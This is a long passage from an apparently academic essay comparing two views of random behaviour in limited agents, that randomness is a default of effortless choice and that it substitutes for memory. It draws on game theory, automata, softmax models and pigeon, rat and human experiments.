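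A player with only four random bits for ten rounds can follow at most 2⁴, or 16, different plans. An opponent who knows the player's method can list all 16 and, in each round, bet on the move that most of the remaining plans would make. Each lost bet rules out at least half of the remaining plans.

Budinich and Fortnow prove that, on average, the opponent's winnings plus the number of bits the opponent has learned about the player's plan rise by at least one in every round. Over ten rounds the total rises by at least ten, and only four bits can be learned, so the opponent wins at least six units on average. The player can limit the average loss to six by tossing a coin in each of the first four rounds and following a fixed pattern afterwards.

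In general, a player with (1 − γ)n bits can lose at least γ per round. An approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by changing strategy, exists if and only if both players have at least that many bits. Limited randomness does less harm if the game goes on forever but later rounds count for less. For example, if each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the rounds after the 44th together make up less than 1% of the total. A player who randomises for 44 rounds and then follows a fixed pattern can therefore lose very little.

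Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extend the result to every two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and a single round requires randomness. In these games, the number of random bits needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They also show that some other games need only a fixed number of bits, regardless of length, even though a single round has no equilibrium without randomness. This happens when, for each player, some equilibrium of the single round gives that player a better payoff than the worst the others could force on them.

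The proof is related to a standard argument about cooperation. The players can follow a fixed sequence of moves for most of the game because each would lose more from the others' punishment than they could gain by deviating. Randomness is therefore a burden mainly when players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

The opponent who lists every plan also needs enormous computing power. In a game of 1,000 rounds against a player with 100 random bits, the opponent must track about 10³⁰ plans. If the opponent has limited time, the player can save random bits by using a pseudorandom generator. Budinich and Fortnow prove that when both players must run in polynomial time, this kind of saving is possible if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist.

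For zero-sum games in general, Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions do not exist, a player with limited time can still exploit an opponent who uses too few random bits, though the guaranteed gain may be much smaller than for a player with unlimited time. So an agent facing an opponent with limited computing power may need very little true randomness, but it then has to run a pseudorandom generator, which needs memory.

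### Memory hidden in the coin

Pseudorandomness poses a problem for the resource view, on which chance can stand in for memory, because generating it requires memory. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that has to store a number and update it with each output. Without that stored number, it would produce the same output every time.

Suppose we give the absent-minded driver such a generator. The number it stores at the second exit differs from the one it stored at the first, so he could check the number to tell which exit he has reached. He could then get home every time, whereas with a real coin, whatever its bias, he gets home at most a quarter of the time. The stored number is a form of memory, which the driver is supposed to lack, and he wastes it if he uses the generator only as a substitute for a coin.

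Even a real coin can require extra memory if it has the wrong bias. The two-state machine that distinguishes the 99% coin from the 90% coin works best when it returns to its first guess with a probability of about 0.034 after each head. If it can toss a fair coin only once each time, it has to return either half the time or always, and it is right at most 58% of the time, compared with 77% at the best probability. It could get close to that probability by returning only when five tosses of the fair coin all land heads, which has a probability of 1/32. But it would have to toss five coins at once, because making the tosses one at a time requires extra states to count them.

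The objection does not apply to physical noise that already has a suitable probability. An agent that uses noise from a neuron or a radioactive atom does not have to store anything between choices, and it cannot tell from the outcome how many choices it has made. If Icard's assumption of a free coin is ever literally true, it is probably in cases like this. Collecting the noise and turning it into the right probabilities would still take resources, and we do not know how much a brain would need.

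Digital computers usually have no source of randomness, so Chandrasekaran argued that any memory they use to randomise should count towards the total. Hellman replied that memory in these computers should be measured in bits, and that a deterministic machine needs only a fixed number of extra bits to match the best randomised one. When a task requires a lot of memory, the theory of randomised machines therefore still gives a good estimate of how much a deterministic computer needs.

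This reply accepts much of the objection. Hellman claims only that a computer doesn't have to randomise, not that it can do so for free. His deterministic machines set aside no memory for generating pseudorandom numbers, and he thinks dividing the memory this way would be far from optimal.

The two coins show how large the waste can be. A simple generator that cycles through its states needs about 30 of them to produce an event 3.4% of the time. Combining it with the two-state learner gives a deterministic machine with about 60 states, which would be wrong 23% of the time even if the generator worked perfectly. The eleven-state machine that looks for ten heads in a row is wrong slightly less often.

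## What experiments on animals and people show

Both views predict that an agent will act less randomly if it has more time to think or more memory to hold a better plan. So an experiment doesn't favour either view if it shows only that hurried people or forgetful animals act more randomly.

Other changes do separate the views:

| Change | Default view | Resource view |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs become ten times as large | Less randomness | No change |
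| All actions become equally good | The agent returns to its default | The agent has no reason to randomise |
| The best fixed plan becomes slightly too long to remember | More randomness only if the longer plan is harder to find | The agent starts to randomise |

In the softmax rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. The same change in payoffs doesn't alter the absent-minded driver's best strategy, which is to leave the motorway with probability 1/3 whether getting home is worth 4 or 40.

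The default view also predicts that an agent's mistakes will mostly be actions that are habitual or nearly as good as the best one. In the example with three actions, a uniform default and β = 2, about 73% of the mistakes are choices of the middle action. An agent that uses chance in place of memory makes a different kind of mistake: it does something useful at the wrong time.

### Pigeons that run out of patterns

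The best-known evidence for the resource view comes from *Learning variable and stereotypical sequences of responses* (Machado, 1993). Pigeons pecked a left or right key, and their chance of getting food depended on how evenly they produced all possible sequences of a given length.

For sequences of length one, a bird only has to peck each key equally often, so it can alternate between L and R. For length two, it has to produce LL, LR, RL and RR equally often, and repeating LLRR does this. For length three, it has to balance eight sequences, and the shortest pattern that works has eight steps, such as LLLRLRRR. A shorter pattern misses at least one of the eight, because each step in a repeating pattern begins only one sequence of length three.

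Icard reports that the pigeons routinely learned to alternate, and learned the pattern LLRR with slightly more difficulty. None learned the eight-step pattern. Instead, almost all ended up pecking in a way that a series of statistical tests could not distinguish from independent coin tosses.

Random pecking is a good substitute for the eight-step pattern. In 80 pecks, the pattern produces each three-peck sequence about ten times. A fair coin also produces each one about ten times on average, though the actual count is typically two to four higher or lower. A bird that kept repeating LLRR would produce only four of the eight possible sequences.

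The resource view predicts this if an eight-step pattern is too long for a pigeon to remember. But the pattern is also hard to find, and Icard accepts that this could be part of the explanation. A bird with an excellent memory might peck at random only because it had never found LLLRLRRR.

An earlier study makes the memory explanation less convincing. Machado (1992), in *Behavioral Variability and Frequency-Dependent Selection*, also rewarded pigeons for balancing sequences of length two, and two of the four birds pecked at random although LLRR would have worked. Pigeons can remember patterns of this length. Page and Neuringer (1985), in *Variability is an operant*, taught pigeons the five-step pattern LRRLL. They used different birds, and each attempt had a clear beginning, which makes a pattern easier to follow. Still, the two random birds in Machado's study probably failed to find a pattern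 they could have remembered. Machado concludes that pigeons behave randomly when they can't acquire the fixed pattern, which could be because they can't remember it or because they don't find it.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by teaching pigeons the eight-step pattern directly and then rewarding them for balance again. If the pigeons kept using the pattern, their earlier problem would have been finding it. If they couldn't learn it, the problem would be memory.

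In the length-three experiment, the pigeons' pecking became random during training. The default view can explain why a bird that has not found a pattern pecks at random, but this change is harder for it to explain, because pigeons that started from a uniform default should have pecked randomly from the beginning.

### Rewarding variety

Researchers once disagreed about whether animals can learn to vary their behaviour. In *Failure to produce response variability with reinforcement*, Schwartz (1982) required pigeons to peck each of two keys four times, in a different order from the previous trial, to earn a reward. The birds succeeded on only 36% of trials and often repeated a favourite sequence. Schwartz concluded that rewards could not produce variability.

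Page and Neuringer found that the pigeons had little to gain from pecking at random in this task. It required four pecks on each key, but only 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks meet that requirement, and a computer program that chose keys at random earned a reward on 29% of trials. When they dropped the requirement, their pigeons succeeded on more than 90% of trials.

They then made the task much harder in a different way. To earn food, a pigeon had to produce a sequence of eight pecks that differed from each of its previous 50 sequences. A bird that tosses a fair coin for each peck succeeds with probability (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 82%, without remembering anything. A bird that repeats a fixed pattern of pecks needs one with at least 51 steps. With a shorter pattern, every sequence would eventually match one from the last 50 trials, and the bird would stop earning food.

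The pigeons produced about 75% of the 256 possible sequences. Animals tend to vary more when rewards stop, so Page and Neuringer tested whether unrewarded trials explained this variety by giving each bird food on the same schedule as before, whatever it pecked. The birds then produced only about 20% of the possible sequences, which showed that they had varied earlier because variety earned food, and not just because some trials went unrewarded.

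The birds became much more repetitive when food no longer depended on which keys they pecked. This is a serious problem for a uniform default, because all sequences were then equally good and the birds should have become as random as possible. In Machado's 1992 study of four-peck sequences, pigeons were also roughly random when each sequence had to differ from recent ones and strongly repetitive when it didn't, although they were equally likely to get food in both conditions.

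A default based on habit fits these results better. Under policy compression, for example, a bird has no reason to stop repeating the same sequence unless variety is rewarded. But if repetition is the default, a bird has to depart from it to peck randomly, so we can no longer explain random pecking as what a bird does when it makes no effort.

Another experiment fits the default view better. Machado (1997), in *Increasing the variability of response sequences in pigeons*, gave pigeons food for any sequence of eight pecks that switched between the keys a certain number of times. The pigeons could have earned every reward by repeating one sequence, but they varied anyway. The resource view gives no reason for this variation, while on the default view they varied because they had no reason to settle on one of several equally good sequences. Another possibility is that they had simply learned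 to switch keys fairly often without tracking exactly when, which would produce many different sequences.

Researchers also disagree about what animals learn when experimenters reward variety. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* describes Machado's explanation, in which rewards strengthen whichever responses are currently weak, and the lack of rewards weakens those that are currently strong. As each response becomes common, it stops earning rewards and another replaces it, so the animals vary their responses without ever learning to be random as such. Barba's balance hypothesis is similar.

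If this is right, the pigeons may have used quite a lot of memory. The strength of each response depends on how often the bird has made it and what happened afterwards, so the strengths record the past. A bird with such a record could produce pecks that look random without using any random process. Statistical tests of the pecks can't show whether the bird relied on memory or chance, so we need experiments that interfere with memory directly.

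### Taking memory away

If an animal chooses each response by remembering the one before, a long enough pause between responses should disrupt its behaviour, but a pause should do no harm if the animal chooses at random. Neuringer (1991) tested this with two groups of rats that pressed left and right levers four times per trial. One group had to repeat LLRR, and the other had to produce a sequence that differed from those on the last five trials. He then made the rats wait up to 20 seconds between presses.

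The rats that repeated LLRR coped with pauses of up to six seconds but did much worse with longer ones. The rats that had to vary improved as the pauses grew to six seconds and still did well with longer ones, so they evidently weren't relying on memories of recent presses that faded in a few seconds. Cohen, Neuringer and Rhodes (1990) found that alcohol also disrupts repetition more than variation.

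This is some of the strongest evidence that animals can act randomly without using short-term memory. It supports one part of the resource view, that an agent can act randomly even when it can't remember what it has just done. But it doesn't show that the rats varied their behavior because they lacked memory, and a defender of the default view would also expect randomness to persist when memory fails.

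The increase in randomness with longer pauses is harder to explain under the default view. If rats are random until they have had time to think, more time should have made them less random. A possible explanation is that their immediate default is repetition, so that they tend to press the same lever again when they respond quickly, and that this tendency fades during a pause.

We can see how useful the pause test is from a study of people who behaved very irregularly but were not random at all. Neuringer and Voss (1993) trained students to produce a series of numbers that follows the rule

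xₙ = t xₙ₋₁(1 − xₙ₋₁),

with t close to 4. With t equal to 4 and a start at 0.3, the series continues 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02. It looks like noise, but each number completely determines the next. After training, the rule accounted for 72% of the variation in one student's responses and at least 98% in those of three others. When the researchers later made people wait between responses, their numbers followed the rule less and less closely. Their irregular behaviour had depended on memory, unlike that of Neuringer's rats.

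Other experiments make the task gradually harder to see when animals abandon fixed plans. Manabe and colleagues (1997) rewarded budgerigars for songs that differed from their most recent ones. When a song had to differ from the last one, the birds mainly sang two songs, and when it had to differ from the last two, they used three, in each case the smallest number that works. When it had to differ from the last three, one bird's songs became considerably more varied, although four songs would have been enough. This resembles the behavior of Machado's pigeons, but a change in one bird isn't much evidence.

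The resource view also predicts that an agent with more memory than a pigeon will keep using a fixed plan on tasks where the pigeon would choose at random. Souza, Pontes and Abreu-Rodrigues (2012) describe an experiment in which Schwartz gave college students the same requirement as Page and Neuringer's pigeons, to produce sequences of eight keypresses that differed from each of their last 50 sequences. The students succeeded almost 100% of the time, and all of them said they had used systematic rules. One possible rule is to treat the two keys as zero and one and count up in binary, which gives 256 different sequences before any repeats.

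Tossing coins would have succeeded on only 82% of trials, so the students had a good reason to use rules. This comparison supports the resource view, but people differ from pigeons in more than memory. The students could also understand instructions and work out a rule in advance. As with the eight-step pattern, we don't know whether the pigeons couldn't remember a good plan or couldn't find one.

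### Rats against an opponent

Animals have a different reason to be random when they compete. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo and colleagues (2014) had rats make repeated choices against a computer program that tried to predict what they would choose. The rats used the history of the game to predict versions of the program they could beat. When a version was too strong to beat this way, they switched to choices that looked random, and they ignored the results of their earlier choices.

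The rats behaved much as the resource view predicts. They used a strategy when they had one that worked and chose at random when they didn't. But the strong opponent responded to patterns, so even a rat with perfect memory could have had reason to be unpredictable. The experiment therefore shows that rats can turn on randomness when it helps them, but not that they use it in place of memory.

Tervo and colleagues also found that in the random mode, the rats stopped making normal use of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps animals learn from the results of their actions. The researchers could switch rats between the two modes by changing the signals this region receives from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells that releases noradrenaline.

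This fits the default view well. The rats seem to have become random by disengaging a process that normally lets experience guide their choices, rather than by adding a special process for generating randomness. If so, the default view could explain how the brain produces randomness and the resource view could explain how the animal uses it, so the two views need not conflict here.

Page and Neuringer also found that pigeons could repeat LRRLL when the keys were blue and vary their sequences when the keys were red. When the researchers swapped the colours, the birds swapped their behaviour too. This result alone could mean that the birds made an effort to be precise only when precision earned food. But Denney and Neuringer (1998) found a similar effect without any reward for repetition. Their rats varied more when a signal meant that variety would earn food than when another meant that food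 would come equally often whatever they did. The rats had no reason to be precise under either signal, so a default towards randomness doesn't by itself explain the difference.

### Changing the time limit and the reward

Experiments with time limits test the default view more directly, because they can show what people do when they have to stop thinking early. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave people combinatorial puzzles under different time limits and compared their answers with Ortega and Braun's model. As the time limits got shorter, people gradually fell back on choice patterns they had learned earlier.

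When people had less time, they made more mistakes and their choices moved towards habits. If they had started from a uniform default, their choices should have spread out evenly. Lai and Gershman's participants also favoured a frequently correct key when they had only one second to respond. Both results support a default that depends on experience.

These results don't count against the resource view in general, because neither task gave people a reason to use chance in place of memory. Tossing a coin to solve a puzzle only produces a guess. Someone could choose randomly by default when solving puzzles and still use randomness as a resource when repeating a task without keeping track of what they have already done.

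On the default view, larger rewards should make people less random, and Liu and colleagues' participants did use more information when more money was at stake. But their task rewarded people for responding correctly to pictures, so more information always helped. Changing the reward in a task where randomness helps would separate the views better.

Grunow and Neuringer (2002) trained four groups of rats, each of which had to reach a different level of variability to earn food. The rats first received food every time they met the requirement, then at most about once per minute, and later at most about once every five minutes.

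As rewards became rarer, the rats that needed only a little variability to earn them became slightly more variable, while those that needed a lot became slightly less so. The two groups in between stayed about the same. Both changes were statistically significant, but how much variability a group needed had a much larger effect than how often it received food.

Neither view in its simple form explains all of these results. If the default were uniform, weaker rewards should have made every group more random. If the rats could use randomness without effort whenever it helped, weaker rewards should have made no difference, because the same behaviour still earned the most food. A moderately variable default could explain the results in all four groups. Under the softmax rule, weaker rewards bring an agent closer to its default, whether its behaviour was more or less variable than that default.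 On this reading, both strict repetition and high variability took the rats some effort.

We should be cautious about this explanation, because making rewards rarer changes more than the stakes. A rat that goes several minutes without food may become less attentive or less certain about what earns it. An experimenter could avoid this by changing the size of each reward but not how often rewards come.

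### Noise before the moment of choice

Behaviour can also look random without any random choice, because a person who always chooses what looks best will seem random if what looks best keeps changing. Icard includes a derivation of the softmax rule based on this idea. Suppose the agent's estimate of each action's utility contains random noise, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule exactly.

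We therefore can't tell from the choice probabilities alone whether someone weighed the options perfectly and then chose at random, or weighed them badly and then chose the apparent best. We can learn more by varying how much evidence the person has to combine.

Suppose each piece of evidence favours the right answer by one unit, and one brain adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 each time it takes in a piece. Noise from separate steps partly cancels, so the total noise has a standard deviation of 4 after four pieces and 8 after sixteen. A second brain adds up the evidence perfectly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 when it chooses.

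| Pieces of evidence | Errors with noise at every step | Errors with noise only at the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 16 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

The two brains are equally accurate with four pieces of evidence, but with sixteen, the one with noise at every step makes several hundred times as many errors as the other.

Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, had people combine several ambiguous visual cues. They separated errors in seeing the cues, combining them, and selecting a response. Most of the shortfall from ideal performance came from combining the cues. Random imprecision accounted for about two thirds of that portion, and systematic departures from the best use of the evidence accounted for the rest.

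Learning can be noisy too. When people repeatedly choose between options whose rewards change over time, they sometimes take the one that has recently been less rewarding. Findling and colleagues (2019), in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, found that most of these choices came from noise in how people updated their estimates of each option's value. Researchers often interpret such choices as exploration, in which people give up some reward now to learn more about the alternative.

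An error in learning differs from a random choice because it lasts. A person who overestimates an option carries that error into later choices until further experience corrects it, whereas picking the worse option by chance does not affect the next choice unless the person learns something new from the result. Findling and colleagues also related the noise in learning to activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and to changes in pupil size.

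The results don't fit either view neatly. The thinking itself introduced the randomness, so people didn't start out acting at random and stop once they had thought enough. They also weren't using chance to carry out a plan they couldn't remember. The noise usually made their choices worse, and in these tasks a person with precise estimates would have done better without it.

A supporter of the default view could reply that effort makes thinking more precise, so β measures the precision of people's estimates rather than the precision of their final choice. That seems reasonable, but it changes the model's predictions. People can't correct wrong estimates by trying harder at the last moment, so offering them more money just before a choice should do little to make it less random, but offering it while they are still learning could help.

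## What each kind of model gains and gives up

We can compare the two kinds of model by applying both to the mayor's umbrella. The weather repeats rain, rain, sun, and the mayor scores 1 each day the choice suits the weather.

Suppose first that the mayor remembers only yesterday's weather, has a uniform default and follows the softmax rule with β = 3. After a sunny day it always rains, so taking the umbrella is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. The mayor takes it with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. After a rainy day, rain and sun are equally likely, so both choices are worth ½ and the mayor takes the umbrella half the time. The average payoff is

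⅓ × 0.953 + ⅔ × 0.5 ≈ 0.65.

As β grows, the mistakes after sunny days disappear and the payoff rises towards 2/3. It can't go higher, because the mayor can't predict from yesterday's rain whether it will rain again. However large β is, the mayor still makes each choice half the time after rainy days, but only because the two choices have the same expected payoff. If the default were the mayor's own habits, as in policy compression, this randomness would disappear too. The mayor would take the umbrella every day, which also earns 2/3 and requires no information about the weather.

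The randomised automaton with two states earns 3/4. It has one bit of memory, as does the softmax mayor, who remembers yesterday's weather. But the softmax mayor's bit always records the weather, while the automaton's state depends partly on its earlier random moves. Both mayors are right on the first rainy day if β is very large. The difference in what they store affects what they do on the second rainy day and the sunny day that follows.

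| Second rainy day, then sunny day | Softmax mayor, very large β | Two-state automaton | Days right out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, then none | 25% | 25% | 3 |
| Umbrella both days | 25% | 25% | 2 |
| No umbrella either day | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| None, then umbrella | 25% | 0% | 1 |

The automaton has no more perfect cycles than the softmax mayor, but it does better because it never gets both days wrong. If it leaves the umbrella at home on a rainy day, it stays in that state and leaves it at home the next day too. The softmax mayor draws again each morning with no record of the last draw, so it can get both days wrong.

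More capacity makes both mayors less random, in different ways. If thinking takes less effort, the softmax mayor's payoff rises from 0.65 towards 0.67, and the automaton is unaffected. If the softmax mayor can remember two days of weather instead of one, the next day is always predictable, and the mayor's payoff at β = 3 rises to 0.95, though its choices are still slightly random. If the automaton gets a third state, it is right every day and stops randomising.

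The models' predictions would also differ if we added another rainy day. The two-state automaton would gain nothing by randomising, as we saw earlier, but the softmax mayor with β = 3 and one day's memory would still randomise, taking the umbrella about 73% of the time after rain.

### What a formula with two ingredients leaves out

To get these numbers from the default model, we only had to choose β and a default, look up the expected utilities and apply a formula. We did not have to say what kind of machine the mayor is, so the same formula can describe a person, a pigeon or a crowd of shoppers.

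However, the formula takes the expected utilities as given, and working them out may be the hardest part of a decision. Researchers also usually estimate β from the choices they want to explain. Icard argues that β should reflect opportunity cost, the value of what else the agent could do with the same time or energy. A mayor in a budget crisis should then have a lower β than one with a free morning. He adds that β must be the same for every strategy the agent could use in a situation, which limits a modeller's freedom to invent costs that justify a particular behaviour. But without a separate measure of opportunity cost, we can't check whether a fitted β has the right value.

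Probability matching, a well-known finding, shows how much the modeller still has to choose. If one lever pays off 70% of the time and another pays off the remaining 30%, people often pull the first about 70% of the time, although always pulling it would earn more. The softmax rule with a uniform default reproduces this if β is about 2.1. If the odds change to 90% and 10%, the same β predicts that people will pull the better lever 84% of the time, not the 90% that matching requires. We could raise β to about 2.7 to fit the second case. Or we could follow one of Icard's examples and define the value of a guess as the logarithm of the probability that it is right. The rule then gives exact matching in both cases with β = 1.

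Matching also follows from a model without β. Suppose people imagine one possible outcome, drawn at random in proportion to its probability, and bet on it. If they instead imagined three outcomes and bet on the majority, they would choose the 70% lever 78% of the time. Thinking longer makes choices less random here too, but the agent spends its effort drawing samples instead of moving away from a default.

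### The same rule without a cost of thinking

The softmax rule does not even require that thinking be costly. Imagine that each action has an alarm clock, and the agent takes the action whose clock rings first. The clock for action a rings at a random time, at a constant rate w(a) = e^(βEU(a)), so better actions tend to ring sooner. The chance that it hasn't rung by time t is e^(−w(a)t). For a to win at time t, its clock must ring then and all the others must still be silent, so the probability that a wins is

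∫ w(a) e^(−w(a)t) · Π e^(−w(b)t) dt = ∫ w(a) e^(−Wt) dt = w(a)/W,

where the product covers every other action b, W is the sum of all the rates, and t runs from zero to infinity. This is the softmax rule with a uniform default.

Taking the negative logarithm of each clock's ringing time and dividing by β gives EU(a) plus noise that has the same Gumbel distribution for every action. The first clock to ring therefore belongs to the action with the highest noisy utility, which is why the Gumbel noise mentioned earlier leads to the softmax rule. Icard gives a similar proof, which Luce and Suppes published in 1965 and credited to Holman and Marley.

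We can reproduce other defaults by multiplying each rate by δ(a). This gives the general softmax rule, which is equivalent to adding a fixed bonus of ln δ(a)/β to each action's utility. A habit that takes effort to overcome therefore leads to the same choices as a mild liking for the familiar action.

The noise can also come from differences between people. In economists' random utility models, each person may choose the best option with certainty, and the choices look random only because the researcher doesn't know everyone's tastes. In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2021) extend this idea to games between populations. They assume that every player is rational, that this is common belief, and that players' beliefs fit the distribution of individual quirks. Every quantal response equilibrium is consistent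 with these assumptions, so what looks like widespread error could come from players who make no errors.

A good fit to the softmax rule is therefore evidence that deliberation takes effort only if the fitted β also changes with time pressure or some other measure of effort.

### When errors can explain anything

If we don't specify the form of the noise, the model can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues show how to choose errors that produce a desired result in a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2, and we can do the same with the umbrella. Suppose that after sunny days, when rain is certain, a mayor leaves the umbrella at home 90% of the time, even though taking it is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0.

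One possible explanation is that the mayor correctly judges the value of taking the umbrella but misjudges the value of leaving it. The mayor overestimates that value by 2 with probability 0.9 and underestimates it by 18 with probability 0.1. These errors average zero, so the mayor is not biased, but leaving the umbrella looks better nine times out of ten.

Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't prevent this, because the errors can still depend on each other. For example, both could be spread evenly over a dial that runs from −10 to 10 and wraps around, with the error for leaving the umbrella always 2 units ahead of the error for taking it. The error for leaving it is then larger by 2 on 90% of the dial and smaller by 18 on the rest, so the mayor behaves exactly as before.

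Haile and colleagues prove that either trick works for any number of actions and players, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. They calculate what each of a player's actions would earn against the observed behaviour of the others, then choose errors for that player that make the noisy best choice match the observed frequencies. Once they have done this for every player, each one is responding, with noise, to what the others actually do, so the observed behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium. Repeating the same game a thousand times can't refute the theory, because some choice of errors will always match the frequencies.

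The proof fails under the usual assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the softmax rule with a uniform default, the ratio of the first action's frequency to the second's must equal the ratio of the second's to the third's. Frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10% would therefore refute the rule at any β, because those ratios are 2 and 3. With only two actions, though, some β fits any case in which people choose the better one more than half the time.

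Haile and colleagues did not think their result refuted quantal response equilibrium. They recommend testing it across several games, assuming that the errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. Under that assumption, if we rank a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose, the combined frequency of the actions at the top of the list should not fall. Removing one action should not make any of the others less frequent either, provided that the others' expected payoffs stay the same.

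Such tests had produced mixed results at the time. In one experiment on the traveller's dilemma, a game about competing claims for lost luggage, a single error distribution fitted behaviour across different payoffs. But a formal test on auctions rejected a fixed distribution, and another study found that a fixed distribution did poorly across several games. Most studies avoided the issue by estimating a new β for each version of a game.

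Goeree and colleagues agree that the errors need restrictions, but place theirs on the responses instead. They require that every action have some chance of being chosen, that actions with higher expected payoffs be chosen more often, that choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, and that an action become more frequent when its own expected payoff rises. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) shows that, under restrictions like these, behaviour can approach only some of a game's Nash equilibria.

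For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if the other player might choose A, A is worth more than B, and a player who favours better actions must choose A more than half the time. If people nearly always chose B, the theory would be wrong.

*Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, a later reply by Goeree, Holt and colleagues, acknowledges the complaint that researchers have to pick a particular formula. It offers a solution that needs no formula and predicts a set of possible behaviours instead of a single one. This makes the theory less arbitrary but harder to refute, because observed behaviour is more likely to fall within a set than to match a single prediction.

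### Which machine?

In an automaton model, the limit on the agent is explicit, and we can prove that randomness helps the agent. The umbrella model also predicts, without any fitted parameter, that a mayor with two states will switch after half the rainy days on which a switch is possible, and will never take the umbrella on a sunny day after leaving it at home the day before.

But we have to choose the number of states, and we rarely know how many a real agent has. If we choose it after watching the mayor, we can explain random behaviour with two states and perfect behaviour with three. We are then fitting the number of states to the behaviour, much as we would fit β.

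How complex a rule appears also depends on the kind of machine used to model the agent. Kalai and Solan point out that an automaton needs 365 states to count to 365, whereas the task is simple for a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, which has a short program and an unlimited tape to write on. The count fits in nine binary digits. Kalai and Solan conclude that automata exaggerate the complexity of some rules and that there is no agreed way to measure simplicity.

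Whether the machine takes the weather as input matters as much. In the town with long seasons, a two-state automaton that does so needs no count of days. Without that input, a machine has to count every day of the year, and leap years would make its task much harder. The same mayor could therefore look simple or hopelessly overloaded, depending on which machine we chose.

Kalai and Solan defend their example by arguing that a rule with two states is simple by almost any standard, so the example at least connects chance with very simple rules. This is fair, but it also suggests that the example is narrow. The mayor needs chance only when limited to one bit of memory, and even a pencil mark on a calendar could supply the second bit that makes chance useless.

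The benefit of randomness can also depend on how long the agent keeps acting. The mayor's random rule never does worse than the constant umbrella over a full cycle, so its benefit starts at once. But Hellman and Cover's two-state learner is less accurate than a deterministic machine for the first 58 flips, so an animal that has to decide within that time would do better with the deterministic machine.

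Finally, most automaton models deduct nothing from the payoff for random moves. Kalai and Solan leave open whether randomising is still worthwhile when random moves reduce the payoff, but we can answer this for the mayor. At p = ½, the random rule gains a quarter of a day's payoff per cycle and uses 1.5 random draws on average, so it is worthwhile if each draw reduces the payoff by less than about a sixth of a day's payoff. The mayor can raise this limit slightly, to 0.17, by switching more often and so drawing less.

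### Finding the best machine

Kalai and Solan say they want to identify the best simple rule, not to explain how anyone finds it. They suggest that an able manager might work it out and pass it down to a less able subordinate. That makes sense for a robot, which has a designer, but not for a pigeon, which has nobody to work out the rule for it.

The number of deterministic machines to search grows quickly with the number of states. With two actions and two kinds of weather, there are 64 machines with two states, 5,832 with three and about 300 million with five, counting relabelled copies separately and leaving out the choice of starting state. A randomised machine with two states has four probabilities to set, one for each combination of state and weather. Kalai and Solan reduced these to one by reasoning about this particular weather pattern, but an agent can't count on finding such a shortcut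 in other problems.

A clever method might avoid looking at most of the machines, so these numbers don't prove that the search is hard. But Littman's result that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard suggests that it may be, and Icard cites more general findings that identifying the best strategy under a resource limit is often as hard as the original task. Leaving the search to evolution may not help, because evolution also has limited time.

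The default model avoids this problem when the default is fixed and the utilities are known, because the softmax formula then gives the answer immediately. But when the default is the agent's own habits, the default and the agent's choice probabilities depend on each other, and Icard notes that solving for both is difficult. Lai and Gershman therefore used a learning rule to approximate the solution.

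Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that models of limited agents may justify a pattern of behaviour without explaining how people came to behave that way. For some common problems of inference, even an approximate answer of a given accuracy is too hard to compute. Davis thinks researchers should also ask how agents choose what to represent. This question applies to the two mayors, who had one bit each and earned different amounts because they used it to record different things. In the softmax model, we made that choice for the mayor when we defined the situations.

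An agent may not need the best machine, though. Once the mayor's other moves are in place, every switching probability strictly between 0 and 1 beats always choosing the umbrella. A probability of 0.3 earns 0.737, against 0.75 at the optimum. A mayor who started with no randomness and kept any small change that helped would soon get most of the gain, but it is harder to arrive at a machine in which a random switch is useful.

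### Both effects in one model

The same model can include both effects. For example, the mayor could have two states and a habit of switching from the umbrella state to the other one after 10% of rainy days. Changing this probability takes effort, which lowers the mayor's utility by 1/β for each nat of relative entropy every time the choice comes up. The other moves are already right and take no effort.

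If the mayor switches with probability p, the choice comes up 2 − p times per cycle on average. The average payoff after costs is therefore

[2 + p − p² − (2 − p)D/β]/3,

where D is the relative entropy of the new switching probabilities from the habitual ones. The best values of p are as follows.

| β | Best switching probability | Average payoff before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.697 |
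| 3 | 0.23 | 0.725 |
| 30 | 0.455 | 0.749 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.750 |

Here the mayor becomes more random as the penalty on effort falls, whereas with a uniform default we would expect the opposite. This happens because the mayor starts from a nearly deterministic habit and uses effort to move toward the best two-state rule, which is as random as possible. If we add a third state and make β very large, the randomness disappears, because the best rule is now deterministic. We can vary the penalty on effort and the amount of memory separately to see which of them a given piece of randomness depends on.

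Randomness that remains when effort carries no penalty isn't always useful. The softmax mayor still tosses a coin after rainy days, but a fixed choice would do just as well. The two-state automaton, by contrast, would lose a twelfth of a point per day without its random switch.

A combined model, however, has the disadvantages of both approaches. It needs a machine, a default and β, so it can fit more patterns than either model alone. This extra freedom would be justified only in experiments that change memory and incentives independently.

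### Rational or mistaken?

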